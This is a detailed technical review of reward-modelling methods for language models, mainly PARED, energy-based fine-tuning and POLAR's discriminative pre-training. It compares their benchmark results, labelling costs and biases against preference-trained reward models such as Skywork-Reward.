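PARED has no verifier. It reduces each response to eight numbers. Two are helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five measure how much of the response belongs to each of five automatically extracted topics, and the last is length. The discriminator uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. It has only 44 weights, so a developer can inspect them to see what it rewards.

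*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* tests PARED on answers for two audiences, adults and children. GPT-5.1, rather than humans, wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, following instructions for one audience or the other. A single policy learned to answer both audiences, with a separate discriminator for each. A language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained policy with the original model on 400 new prompts per audience. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that the trained policy won.

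| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then reward for helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

For Qwen, PARED improved on SFT by almost seven points, although both used the same demonstrations. Its advantage over DPO is less certain because the 95% intervals overlap. Simply rewarding the two quality scores made the Qwen model worse than SFT alone, which suggests that the discriminator had learned a useful way to weigh the features. But the same reward was the best method for Gemma by 14 points, so the discriminator's advantage depends on the model.

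With only 500 demonstrations, Qwen's win rate was 57.9% after SFT and 64.6% after PARED alone. Running SFT before PARED raised it only to 65.5%. The discriminator therefore seems most useful as a replacement for SFT when demonstrations are scarce, and as a further step after SFT when there are more of them.

It is less clear that PARED succeeded by matching the demonstrations. When Qwen started without SFT, its distance from the demonstrations on the eight features, measured by squared maximum mean discrepancy, fell by 69%. When it started after SFT, the distance was already small at 0.0075, and PARED increased it to 0.0236. Yet this was the run that won 85.8%, so the judge preferred responses that were less like the demonstrations on these features. Part of the gain may come from moving beyond the demonstrations in a direction the judge favors, or from qualities the eight features don't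 measure.

The gain also didn't always come from retraining. A frozen discriminator did almost as well as a retrained one when length was not among the features, but much worse after SFT when length was included.

### Matching features without a discriminator

Energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), from *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi and colleagues, 2026), does not train a discriminator alongside the policy. It takes features from the internal activations of a frozen language model and averages them separately over the demonstrations and the policy's responses. The reward is computed from the gap between the two averages. In practice, EBFT also includes the usual SFT loss.

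The result depends on which features are averaged. Suppose half of the demonstrations are 100 words long and half are 500. A policy that always writes 300 words matches the average length but never writes a response of either length. Adding the square of the length as a feature exposes the difference, because it averages 130,000 for the demonstrations and 90,000 for the policy. EBFT uses many activations as features, and these may encode such distinctions, but the set of features stays the same throughout training.

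Damani and colleagues consider this a limitation, because a discriminator trained on the current policy can find differences that nobody specified in advance. Their argument is strongest for discriminators that are full language models, like theirs. PARED's discriminator is trained adversarially but still resembles EBFT. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* proves that this discriminator has nothing left to detect once the averages of its features, their squares and their products match those of the demonstrations. Retraining it changes how much weight each of these differences gets, but cannot reveal any others.

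### Telling sources apart and choosing the better response

A discriminator can accurately identify where a response came from and still be poor at choosing between two responses from the same model. Suppose every demonstration ends with an offer of further help and no policy response does. A discriminator could identify the source perfectly from that offer alone, but this would not help it rank the policy's responses, because none of them contains the offer.

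*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* measures both abilities. The discriminators learned to separate GPT-5.1 demonstrations from responses by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model. On new examples, their AUC was 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen policy response, so guessing gives 0.5.

The same discriminators then chose the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B responses to each prompt, and the judge compared the choice with another response picked at random from the 16. The chosen response won 58.2% of the decided comparisons. It won 54.1% for adults, which is not clearly better than chance, and 62.7% for children. The 16 responses were often similar, which limited what any selection method could gain.

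Another test suggests that the high AUC depended heavily on which model wrote the text. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the audience instructions and one without, the AUC fell to 0.68, from 0.88 for the two audiences combined in the original test. The discriminator was much worse at recognising the instructed behaviour than at telling two models apart.

In reinforcement learning, the reward model must rank responses from the same policy. Under GRPO, for example, a cue that all of a policy's responses to a prompt share, or all lack, has no effect on training. In POLAR, only the fine-tuning on human rankings directly trains the reward model to do this kind of ranking.

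## What the approach avoids about human preference data, and what it keeps

Dou and colleagues object to human preference data because annotators apply different standards, large sets of good labels are slow and expensive to collect, and reward models trained on them generalise poorly. Another common complaint is that raters favour long or flattering answers. Comparing responses with a target policy avoids some of these problems, but others return when a developer picks the target or fine-tunes the discriminator on human rankings.

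### Disagreement between annotators

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and looked for ways to clean them. People labelling alone reached 81% agreement on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones, while language models alone reached 75% and 63%. A combined method, in which the language models saw similar examples that people had already checked, reached 93% and 84%.

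Random disagreement among annotators does less harm than these figures might suggest. If annotators pick the better of two answers 81% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when that answer scores log(0.81/0.19), or about 1.45, above the other. If they pick it 76% of the time, the gap falls to about 1.15, but the better answer still scores higher. Collecting more labels averages out the noise.

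Cycles are harder to deal with. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce their choices. When the three preferences are equally strong, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. Liu and colleagues expect cycles mainly when answers are nearly tied, when tasks are subjective and when groups of annotators want different things. Their remedy includes a written guideline for each pair. This makes labels more consistent, but they acknowledge that it may lose minority preferences.

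POLAR's pre-training avoids disagreement over labels because each label records which model wrote the text. Disagreement returns in fine-tuning, where staff rank the responses, and in reinforcement learning, where the preferred candidate can depend on which model wrote the reference.

A reference lets a developer keep two standards separate. If one group of annotators wants blunt feedback on an essay and another wants gentle feedback, an ordinary reward model trained on both groups' preferences gives a single score somewhere in between. A discriminator can score the same feedback twice, against a reference from each group. The developer still has to decide which group's reference to use for which user, but that decision is explicit.

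### Length, style and flattery

The RM-Bench benchmark tests whether a reward model scores correct responses higher regardless of style. It pairs a correct response with a very similar one that contains an error, and varies the style of each separately. Liu and colleagues ran many reward models on it, and the table shows how often three of these models scored the correct response higher.

| Reward model | Both responses in the same style | Wrong response in the better style |
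|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The first model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because it usually scored the wrong answer higher when that answer looked better. The third model was also trained on preference pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, yet style affected it far less, so cleaner data can remove much of the bias without a change of method. Size also matters, since a 1-billion-parameter model from the same series scored only 57.8% in the harder condition.

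These results show a bias in reward models but don't show that human raters caused it, because language models or other reward models supplied many of the training labels. RM-Bench also doesn't measure flattery, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. A rater who shares the belief may well mark the agreeable answer as better. Liu and colleagues require a search engine for fact-checking, which would help catch a mistaken date but not undeserved praise for a poem.

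With a discriminator, any bias towards length depends on the reference. In POLAR's strawberry example, the reference was a single sentence, and a correct answer that counted the letters one by one scored about 7 points below a copy of it. Lengthening answers should therefore stop increasing the reward once they resemble the target's, whereas a preference model that simply favours length keeps rewarding longer answers. But if the target is wordy, the policy learns to be wordy, even where users would prefer a short answer.

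Raters' preferences can also reach the trained policy through the target policy. DeepSeek-R1, one of the four models that wrote POLAR's references, was trained partly with preference-based reward models. If those models rewarded flattery and R1 learned to flatter, its references will contain flattery, even though nobody labelled flattering answers as good during POLAR's training.

### Failure outside the training data

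RewardBench, the first widely used test of reward models, measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on the newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. One model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, scored 94.4% on RewardBench but 52.3%, barely better than guessing, on PPE Preference, a set of 16,000 pairs that people labelled on the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena.

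Part of the explanation is that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Leaked test questions seem to explain less. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, reports that RewardBench's maintainers found that about 5,000 of the Skywork-Reward training prompts might overlap with the test. The paper's two reward models scored about half a point higher after they were retrained without those prompts.

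Better preference data helped here, as it did with style. The 8-billion-parameter model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* scored 96.4% on RewardBench and 77.3% on PPE Preference. Its developers ran these tests themselves, but the results are still evidence that reward models trained on preferences need not generalise badly.

A discriminator has a clear advantage on unfamiliar subjects because the reference supplies information about the prompt. An ordinary reward model needs knowledge of the chemistry to score an answer about a rare reaction, while a discriminator can check whether the answer reaches the same product by the same steps as the reference.

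The discriminator is probably less vulnerable to unfamiliar topics than an ordinary reward model, but it can still fail on policies unlike those it was trained on. Late in reinforcement learning, a policy may write in a way that no model in POLAR's pre-training pool did.

### Every criterion has an opposite

Dou and colleagues also argue more generally against starting from preferences. They say that a criterion such as "shortest first" often has an opposite that reverses its order, and that covering every criterion is infeasible in practice and ill-posed in theory. They conclude that pre-training should assume no criterion and that the developer should decide later which behaviour to reward.

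The Bradley-Terry loss shows what would go wrong. Suppose half of the labels prefer the shorter of two responses and half prefer the longer, and let Δ be the gap between the two scores. The average loss is

½ · [ −log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) ]

This is lowest at Δ = 0, so the model learns to give both responses the same score. Each label records a definite preference about length, but the preferences cancel out when combined.

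Conflicting preferences cancel out only if the model can't tell which criterion applies. If half of the inputs begin with "prefer short answers" and the other half with "prefer long answers", a single model can learn both. A discriminator works in much the same way, except that the developer gives the criterion through an example. This is a reason to tell a reward model which standard to use, but not necessarily to take that standard from a target policy, since a written instruction could also specify it.

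People usually want one criterion much more than its opposite. For example, almost nobody wants a mathematics tutor that prefers wrong answers. In the first stage of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, language models rated 73.8% of the preference pairs as low in controversiality and 6.2% as high. Pre-training without a criterion does not capture this broad agreement, so a later stage has to teach it to the reward model.

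POLAR's pre-training doesn't judge which policy is better, but it still gives some differences more weight than others. It trains the reward model to detect whatever distinguishes one policy from another, so a harmless punctuation habit can affect the score much more than a dangerous medical error that every policy in the pool makes equally often.

The argument also leaves open who chooses the target and on what grounds. Dou and colleagues took their references from four models they regarded as state of the art. This preference about whole policies replaces many choices between individual answers, so it takes little work and is easy to explain, but it is coarse. A developer who picks a model for its accuracy also gets its tone, answer length and refusals. With pairwise labels, the developer could instead reward accuracy and penalise wordiness at the same time.

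### What the discriminator can do before fine-tuning

Dou and colleagues also broke down their comparison of POLAR-1.8B with OpenAI's embedding model by category. Each method used the top-ranked response as its reference.

| Category | POLAR, pre-trained only | POLAR, fine-tuned | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 64.5% | 85.5% | 78.1% |
| Science and technology | 66.7% | 79.8% | 72.9% |
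| Brainstorming | 63.5% | 74.8% | 61.8% |
| Question answering | 70.4% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| Chat | 67.8% | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| Harmlessness | 65.7% | 74.2% | 66.1% |
| Coding | 59.2% | 65.8% | 47.1% |
| Standard language tasks | 70.6% | 68.5% | 62.8% |
| Average over all categories | 66.3% | 74.0% | 65.5% |

The pre-trained model did better than guessing, so resemblance to a good answer is some evidence of quality even when nobody has defined quality for the discriminator. Its margin over the 50% expected from guessing was about two-thirds of the fine-tuned model's. The embedding model did about as well, so much of the pre-trained model's accuracy probably comes from having a good reference.

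The embedding model was well ahead of pre-trained POLAR in creative writing, where people might expect recognizing an author's habits to help most. POLAR was ahead in question answering and coding. Fine-tuning raised accuracy most in creative writing, by 21 points. In reasoning, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 69.2% after fine-tuning, but that category may have only 13 questions, so the drop may be due to chance.

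Even the pre-trained model relied on human judgement in this test, because the reference had been chosen using a ranking. Most of the questions appear to come from RMB, a benchmark for reward models. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, RMB's preferences began as GPT-4 ratings, which people then verified. The test therefore measures agreement with a mixture of human and machine judgement.

Dou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is essential for predicting preferences. Their evidence for pre-training comes more from their policy-training experiments, in which discriminators without pre-training did worse.

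### How many labels POLAR saves

Dou and colleagues present needing far fewer labels as one of POLAR's main advantages. Their comparison table lists 150,000 labelled samples for POLAR and about 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B. But they write in their appendix that the Skywork-Reward models were trained on 80,000 pairs, fewer than POLAR used.

The original paper, *Skywork-Reward*, supports the appendix. It lists 81,973 pairs, of which human annotators labelled only 13,930, or 17%. GPT-4 labelled 8,504, and another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the other 59,539. The 40 million figure probably belongs to the later *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose dataset is called SynPref-40M.

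The table below compares POLAR's labelled data with that of several other reward models. WorldPM is a 72-billion-parameter reward model from the developers of Qwen, and InternLM2-Reward comes from the laboratory that developed POLAR.

| Reward model | Labelled examples | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 82,000 pairs | People for 17%, GPT-4 and ArmoRM for the rest |
| POLAR | 150,000 rankings of three responses | Company staff |
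| InternLM2-Reward | Over 2.4 million pairs | People and AI models |
| WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback | 15.1 million pairs | Public forums, plus 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million pairs | Public datasets, filtered by language models and reward models, with people checking some of the first million |

POLAR used far fewer labelled examples than the last three reward models in the table, but nearly twice as many as Skywork-Reward, and about eleven times as many human-labelled ones. The totals for the largest datasets are also a poor measure of annotation costs, because their developers mostly collected existing data instead of paying people to label each pair.

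A fairer test compares reward models trained on the same labels. Dou and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the same rankings as POLAR, but without references or discriminative pre-training. Policies trained against it did worse than those trained against POLAR. This supports the claim that POLAR learns more from each label, though it also uses far more computation.

Even if the reduction from 40 million labels to 150,000 is real, it might also matter less than it sounds. Under the square-root-of-log rule that Aouad and colleagues proposed, having 267 times as many labels would raise the ceiling by only about 21%, and only if the policy is allowed to move far enough from its starting point to use the extra information.

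The quality of labels seems to matter more than their number. In *Skywork-Reward*, a 27-billion-parameter model scored 93.8% on RewardBench after training on the 82,000 selected pairs. It scored 92.6% with the 378,000 pairs that most of them came from, and 88.1% with a different collection of 700,000. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data did not improve on the initial model. With careful curation, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

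The main burden of preference data is the extra work that good labels require. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues started from a reward model that averaged 71.0 across its benchmarks and added data that annotators had checked in three ways. The average rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had a description of what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and strong language models. In a separate comparison, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points. They say that fully automatic curation did not give satisfactory results.

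### The costs that replace labelling

Once trained, a preference model can score a response to any new prompt, but a discriminator also needs a reference for that prompt. Dou and colleagues needed 1.25 million references for their reinforcement-learning runs, more than eight for every human ranking they collected. Models wrote all of them, so there were no annotation costs, but generation still takes money. Paying experts to write references, or people to check the models' answers, could cost more than paying people to choose between two responses. Dou and colleagues list the expense of producing and curating references as a drawback.

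The pre-training corpus only has to be generated once, but this takes a lot of computation. The corpus contains 3.6 trillion tokens, or 24 million tokens of generated text for every human ranking. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per model parameter, and training on a token takes roughly six. If Dou and colleagues drew evenly from the policies that continued ordinary text, those policies averaged about 12 billion parameters, and generating the corpus took more than half as much arithmetic as training POLAR-7B on it. Generation usually uses hardware less efficiently than training, so the hardware time may have been closer to that of training, or above it.

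A laboratory with a large cluster may prefer these costs, since it can buy more computation faster than it can recruit and train annotators. Others can download the released model and pay only for references and fine-tuning. But labelling would probably be cheaper for a small team without a cluster that wanted a discriminator for a new kind of data, such as medical images with text.

The approach could need fewer references if Dou and colleagues' preliminary finding holds and one reference can serve several prompts that call for similar reasoning. Sharing references seems most promising for style and method, since a worked solution to one algebra problem shows how to lay out another. It would help less with facts. If the reference is "Paris." and the question is about the capital of China, the discriminator must rely largely on what it learned in training to score "Beijing." above "Shanghai.",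 as an ordinary reward model does.

### Recognising an answer better than the target's

The strongest reason to keep human preferences is that people can tell when an answer is better than any an available target produces. A reader may know that one explanation of a theorem is the clearest they have seen, even if they couldn't have written it. If they choose it over the others, a preference model can learn from that choice. A discriminator has no comparable way to learn that a response is better than its reference, because it rewards responses for resembling that reference.

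In POLAR's *Dune* example, the original joke would have scored far below a copy of the reference joke even if readers had found the original funnier. Fine-tuning teaches the discriminator something about quality, but the reference is always the best response, so the discriminator is never trained on a candidate that people ranked above the reference.

This limit matters little while the target is much stronger than the policy. Dou and colleagues trained policies of 7 to 32 billion parameters on references from some of the best models of the time, so the policies had plenty to learn before they caught up. The limit matters much more to a developer whose model is already the strongest, or who works in a field where every available model is mediocre. Such a developer could weaken the KL penalty to push the policy past the target, but this would help only if the target's differences from the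 initial policy were improvements.

Some evidence suggests that preference models can learn to recognise good answers without a reference. PPE Correctness, a companion to PPE Preference, supplies 32 responses to each prompt in mathematics, coding and other fields with checkable answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that its reward models selected better responses as the number of candidates grew, except for one of the smaller models on a set of hard science questions. These tasks have known answers, so the result is weaker evidence about essays or advice.

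People's ability to recognize good answers is also limited. The annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses improved the reward model by just 0.4 points, so people may need good tools to judge answers from strong models. Preference labels would be no better than references in a field where no annotator can tell a sound argument from one that only seems sound.

A developer can also make a better target by having people pick the best of several samples. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 10% of the time. A set of 16 samples then has about an 81% chance of containing at least one excellent answer, so if a person picks the best of the 16 for each prompt, about 81% of the chosen answers will be excellent, though no existing model performs that well. The developer could then use a discriminator to train the policy towards those answers. This requires someone to compare 16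 responses for every prompt that needs a reference, whereas a preference model trained on earlier choices can score responses to prompts that nobody has labelled.

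## How well POLAR predicts preferences and trains policies

Dou and colleagues tested whether POLAR could predict which of two responses people prefer, and whether it could supply the reward in reinforcement learning. It beat other reward models at both. Its advantage in prediction comes almost entirely from having a reference and being trained to use one. Pre-training matters much more for training a policy than for predicting preferences.

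### Ranking the second-best response above the third

Most of the test questions come from *RMB*, a public benchmark by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024). They collected about 3,200 prompts from real users, generated answers with 14 language models and had GPT-4 score each answer on a five-point scale. Dou and colleagues used 3,162 of these questions and added a smaller set whose responses people had ranked. As in their comparison with the embedding model, they used the top-ranked response as the reference and counted a reward model as correct if it scored the second-ranked response above the third.

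POLAR was tested against five reward models trained on preferences: two sizes of InternLM2-Reward, two of Skywork-Reward, and WorldPM-72B. Its lead was largest in STEM, where POLAR-7B was correct 81.0% of the time and the best competitor 54.8%, and in creative writing, where the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%.

These categories are small. The published percentages for the reward models are consistent with 84 STEM questions and 76 creative-writing questions. If so, POLAR-7B got 68 STEM questions right and its best competitor got 46. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the exact percentages are uncertain by about 10 points either way. The table shows some of the categories and includes the two strongest competitors from the appendix, scored without a reference.

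| Category | Likely number of questions | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B | Skywork-27B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 84 | 79.8% | 81.0% | 54.8% | 52.4% |
| Creative writing | 76 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 56.6% | 51.3% |
| Question answering | 71 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| Chat | 177 | 75.1% | 79.1% | 72.3% | 69.5% |
| Brainstorming | 159 | 74.8% | 72.3% | 73.6% | 74.8% |
| Role playing | 68 | 70.6% | 67.7% | 70.6% | 75.0% |
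| Standard language tasks | 289 | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| Harmlessness | over 1,000 | 74.2% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 66.8% |
| Reported average, all categories | | 74.0% | 76.3% | 72.4% | 66.7% |

POLAR-1.8B does worse than Skywork-27B on harmlessness and standard language tasks, and worse than InternLM2-20B on role playing. Its average is only 1.6 points higher than Skywork-27B's, which could be noise on a test of this size. POLAR-7B's average is 3.9 points higher than Skywork-27B's. Dou and colleagues highlight a 5.8-point lead over WorldPM-72B. If they used the same average, WorldPM-72B scored about 70.5%, and Skywork-27B was the stronger competitor.

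The average also hides how uneven the results are across categories. If all twelve categories counted equally, POLAR-1.8B would score 74.8% and Skywork-27B 66.5%. The reported averages make sense if harmlessness, where Skywork-27B scores higher than POLAR-1.8B, carries slightly more than half of the weight. The headline categories therefore exaggerate POLAR's advantage on a typical question in this test, and the average understates its advantage on requests for help.

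### Whether the comparison was fair

POLAR's fine-tuning examples had the same layout as the test, but the competitors had never trained on references. Dou and colleagues tried to compensate by scoring each competitor twice, once as usual and once with the reference in the prompt, and reporting the better result.

Adding the reference lowered Skywork-27B's average from 72.4% to 70.6% and InternLM2-20B's from 66.7% to 64.5%. But the prompt showed the reference as the desired output and then told the assistant to "provide your own unique response". A reward model trained to reward instruction-following could reasonably give a close match to the reference a lower score, so this is a poor test of whether ordinary reward models can use a reference.

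Even so, the reference raised InternLM2-20B to 60.7% on STEM and both models to 60.5% on creative writing, above the competitor scores in the headline comparison. Dou and colleagues probably chose the better setting for each model by its overall average. Choosing it separately for each category would reduce POLAR-7B's lead from 26 points to 20 on STEM and from 28 to 25 on creative writing.

OpenAI's embedding model, which wasn't trained on the rankings, also did far better in these two categories than any of the competitors. This suggests that much of the gain comes from comparing responses with a good answer. However, the embedding model's percentages don't fit the same question counts, so its test set may have been slightly different.

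For a cleaner comparison, Dou and colleagues trained two more reward models on POLAR's human rankings, starting from the same InternLM2.5 language models but skipping the discriminative pre-training. Only one was given references. At 7 billion parameters, the model without references scored 54.8% on STEM and the one with them scored 77.4%. On creative writing, references raised the score from 65.8% to 86.8%, slightly above POLAR-7B. Pre-training therefore explains little of the headline improvement.

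The benchmark's GPT-4 labels also limit what its scores can show. Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge a random sample of pairs, and the labels matched these judgments 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. A reward model that predicted those people's choices perfectly would score about the same on the benchmark as POLAR-7B. Above that level, a higher score could mean better agreement with GPT-4 without better agreement with people.

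Dou and colleagues also didn't compare POLAR with GPT-4o and the other general language models that, acting as judges, got the best scores on RMB's own leaderboard, or with Starling-RM-34B, which led the reward models that output a single number. Skywork-27B ranked well below the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. RMB's standard test uses different pairs, so its scores can't be compared directly with POLAR's. Several people, including Dou, worked on both RMB and POLAR. RMB was public before POLAR, so other laboratories could use it too, but a result on an unrelated benchmark would be stronger evidence.

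### Training four policies

For reinforcement learning, Dou and colleagues used PPO to train each of four instruction-following models against each reward model, using the 1.25 million prompts with references from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. They again tested the competing reward models with and without the reference, and these consistently produced better policies without it.

The trained policies were then tested on 20 benchmarks covering open-ended requests, instruction following, coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The table gives the average over all 20. WorldPM-72B was POLAR's best competitor for every policy.

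| Policy | Before training | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

Both sizes of POLAR beat all five competitors on all four policies. That consistency is better evidence than any single margin, especially since the tables report averages over several random seeds but not how much results varied between seeds.

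Three benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, account for about 59% of Llama's total gain and 62% of Qwen2.5-32B's. They consist of open-ended requests, and a language model judges the answers. Llama's score rose from 23.73 to 72.30 on AlpacaEval and from −0.89 to 37.12 on WildBench. On the other 17 benchmarks, Llama gained 4.3 points on average, compared with 9.0 across all 20.

This is partly what a developer would want, because verifiers are hard to write for open-ended requests. But the judges are language models, and two of the four sources of references are OpenAI models. If a judge gives higher scores to the style of such models, a policy that has learned to resemble them will gain on these benchmarks even where users would see no improvement. Human ratings of the trained policies would help to determine whether this is happening.

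The gains on tests with fixed answers are smaller and less consistent. Llama improved from 83.4 to 88.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 51.8 to 56.0 on the harder MATH-500. It barely changed on HumanEval, a coding test, and fell by 10 points on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. Its rise from 46.9 to 67.8 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, may mostly reflect answers in an accepted format. SFT on the references raised the two Qwen models' HellaSwag scores more than POLAR did.

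POLAR also harmed the policies' existing abilities less than competing reward models did. InternLM2-20B raised Llama's AlpacaEval score to 51.68 but lowered its average on the two coding benchmarks from 70.7 to 58.6. POLAR-7B raised that average to 72.1. On a multilingual knowledge test, Qwen2.5-32B fell from 60.4 to 54.3 with WorldPM and rose to 64.8 with POLAR-7B. A reference that contains a working program or a correct fact presumably makes it harder for the policy to gain reward while getting worse at coding or factual recall.

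### What labels, references and pre-training each add

InternLM3-8B was also trained with the two reward models that had no pre-training, so the results show how much each part of POLAR contributes. Before training, the score in the last column was 56.49.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Policy average after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8B, human rankings only | 63.3% | 57.60 |
| 1.8B, references added | 72.6% | 59.45 |
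| 1.8B, pre-training added (POLAR) | 74.0% | 62.60 |
| 7B, human rankings only | 70.8% | 59.73 |
| 7B, references added | 76.5% | 60.76 |
| 7B, pre-training added (POLAR) | 76.3% | 63.18 |

An ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters accounts for 3.24 of the 6.69 points the policy gains, almost half. References add 1.03 points and pre-training adds 2.42. With the smaller reward model, pre-training adds 3.15 points, about half the total gain.

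The ordinary 7B baseline trained a policy that scored 59.73, higher than the policies trained with four of the five outside reward models, including one nearly four times its size. Its training prompts came mostly from the same public datasets as the reinforcement-learning prompts, though no prompt appeared in both. Part of POLAR's lead over outside reward models therefore probably comes from well-matched labels. With those labels held fixed, references and pre-training account for a lead of 3.45 points.

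Pre-training helped mostly with open-ended work. For the 7B model, about four-fifths of the gain from pre-training came from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, WildBench and FoFo, which tests following complex formats. The average gain in coding, general reasoning and knowledge was less than a point. With the same model, references improved coding by 2.3 points and knowledge by 2.0 but left the averages for open-ended requests and instruction following almost unchanged. A reference can show which answer is correct, but a reward model may need more training to use it for judging style and fit. The 1.8B results only partly support this explanation, because references also helped the smaller model with open-ended requests.

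The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the discriminative objective. POLAR-7B saw 3.6 trillion more tokens than the model without pre-training, so some of its advantage could come from longer training on text of any kind. A control would be to continue training the same starting model on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction before fine-tuning it. The breakdown also covers only InternLM3-8B, and it could differ for Llama, where POLAR-7B's lead over WorldPM was largest.

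### Why preference accuracy did not predict training results

Dou and colleagues point out that POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B predict preferences about equally well, although the larger model trains better policies. Its advantage in training is 3.62 points for Llama and 1.92 for Qwen2.5-32B, but under 0.6 for each of the other two policies.

The ablation shows more clearly that a reward model with higher preference accuracy does not always train a better policy. The 7B model with references but no pre-training had the highest preference accuracy of the six, at 76.5%. POLAR-1.8B scored 74.0%, yet it trained a policy that was 1.84 points better.

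Dou and colleagues conclude that standard preference tests may miss distinctions that matter in training. Accuracy measures only which response scored higher, not by how much. Suppose two responses are equally likely before training, and one reward model scores the better response 0.01 higher while another scores it 0.3 higher. Both models are correct on the test. But with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training with the first makes the better response 1.1 times as likely as the other, while training with the second makes it 20 times as likely. Lowering β could fix scores that are uniformly too close together, but not a reward model that gives large gaps to trivial differences and small gaps to serious ones.

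The preference test and reinforcement learning also use different responses. RMB's came from 14 models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to a chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, so a reward model can get many pairs right by recognising which answer came from the stronger model. In reinforcement learning, every response comes from one policy, which changes as it learns to score higher. Training makes overrated responses more common, so a reward model's rare mistakes matter more than in the preference test, where the responses are fixed.

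The test may also be too coarse to separate good reward models, since its labels match human judgments only about three-quarters of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that a harder format, best-of-N, tracked real performance better. In this format, a reward model must score one good response above every worse one in a list. GPT-4o got 81.5% of the ordinary helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of the lists. Best-of-N is closer to what reinforcement learning requires, because one badly overrated response is enough to fail a list.

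### Imitating the same references

POLAR's policies might have improved simply because they had access to 1.25 million good answers. To test this, Dou and colleagues trained all the policies except Llama, three of the four, by SFT on the same prompts and references.

| Policy | Before training | SFT on the references | Reinforcement learning with POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 56.44 | 63.18 |
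| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 54.66 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 65.82 | 70.47 |

The gains and losses from imitation roughly cancelled out. InternLM3-8B rose from 40.8 to 49.7 on Arena-Hard and from 43.1 to 51.5 on FoFo, but fell from 76.0 to 71.0 on MATH-500 and by more than 9 points on each of two general reasoning tests. Qwen2.5-32B scored 75.5 on AlpacaEval after SFT and 78.9 with POLAR, so most of the rise on that benchmark came without a reward model.

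The references may have been poorly suited to imitation because they came from four models with different ways of answering, and SFT pushed the policy towards the exact wording of one sample per prompt. These policies had also already been trained extensively, and new examples could partly undo that training.

The control rules out the simplest explanation, that the references alone produced the gains, but it doesn't show that the reward has to come from a pre-trained discriminator. For InternLM3-8B, the 7B reward model that used references without pre-training reached 60.76, which is 4.32 points above SFT. POLAR scored 6.74 points above SFT. Using the references in reinforcement learning therefore accounted for most of the gain over SFT, and pre-training accounted for the rest.

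### Independent evidence and rival ways to use a reference

Dou and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2025 after peer review, but reviewers do not normally rerun experiments on this scale. No outside group appears to have published a replication of the main results, and the later training runs in *Intern-S1* and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* don't show how good the POLAR reward itself is. The released weights make a partial replication affordable, since a laboratory could train a new policy against POLAR without repeating the pre-training. The most useful policy to train would be one from a model family absent from POLAR's pool.

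POLAR rewards a policy for resembling a reference, whereas one common method, which *RRC* (2026) describes when reviewing earlier work, rewards it for beating one. The policy generates this reference itself by picking its most probable token at every step. A language model judge then compares the reference with another response from the policy, and the reward is the probability that the judge prefers the other response. This method needs no outside answers, and the reference improves as the policy does, but the reward depends entirely on the judge's ability to recognise a better response.

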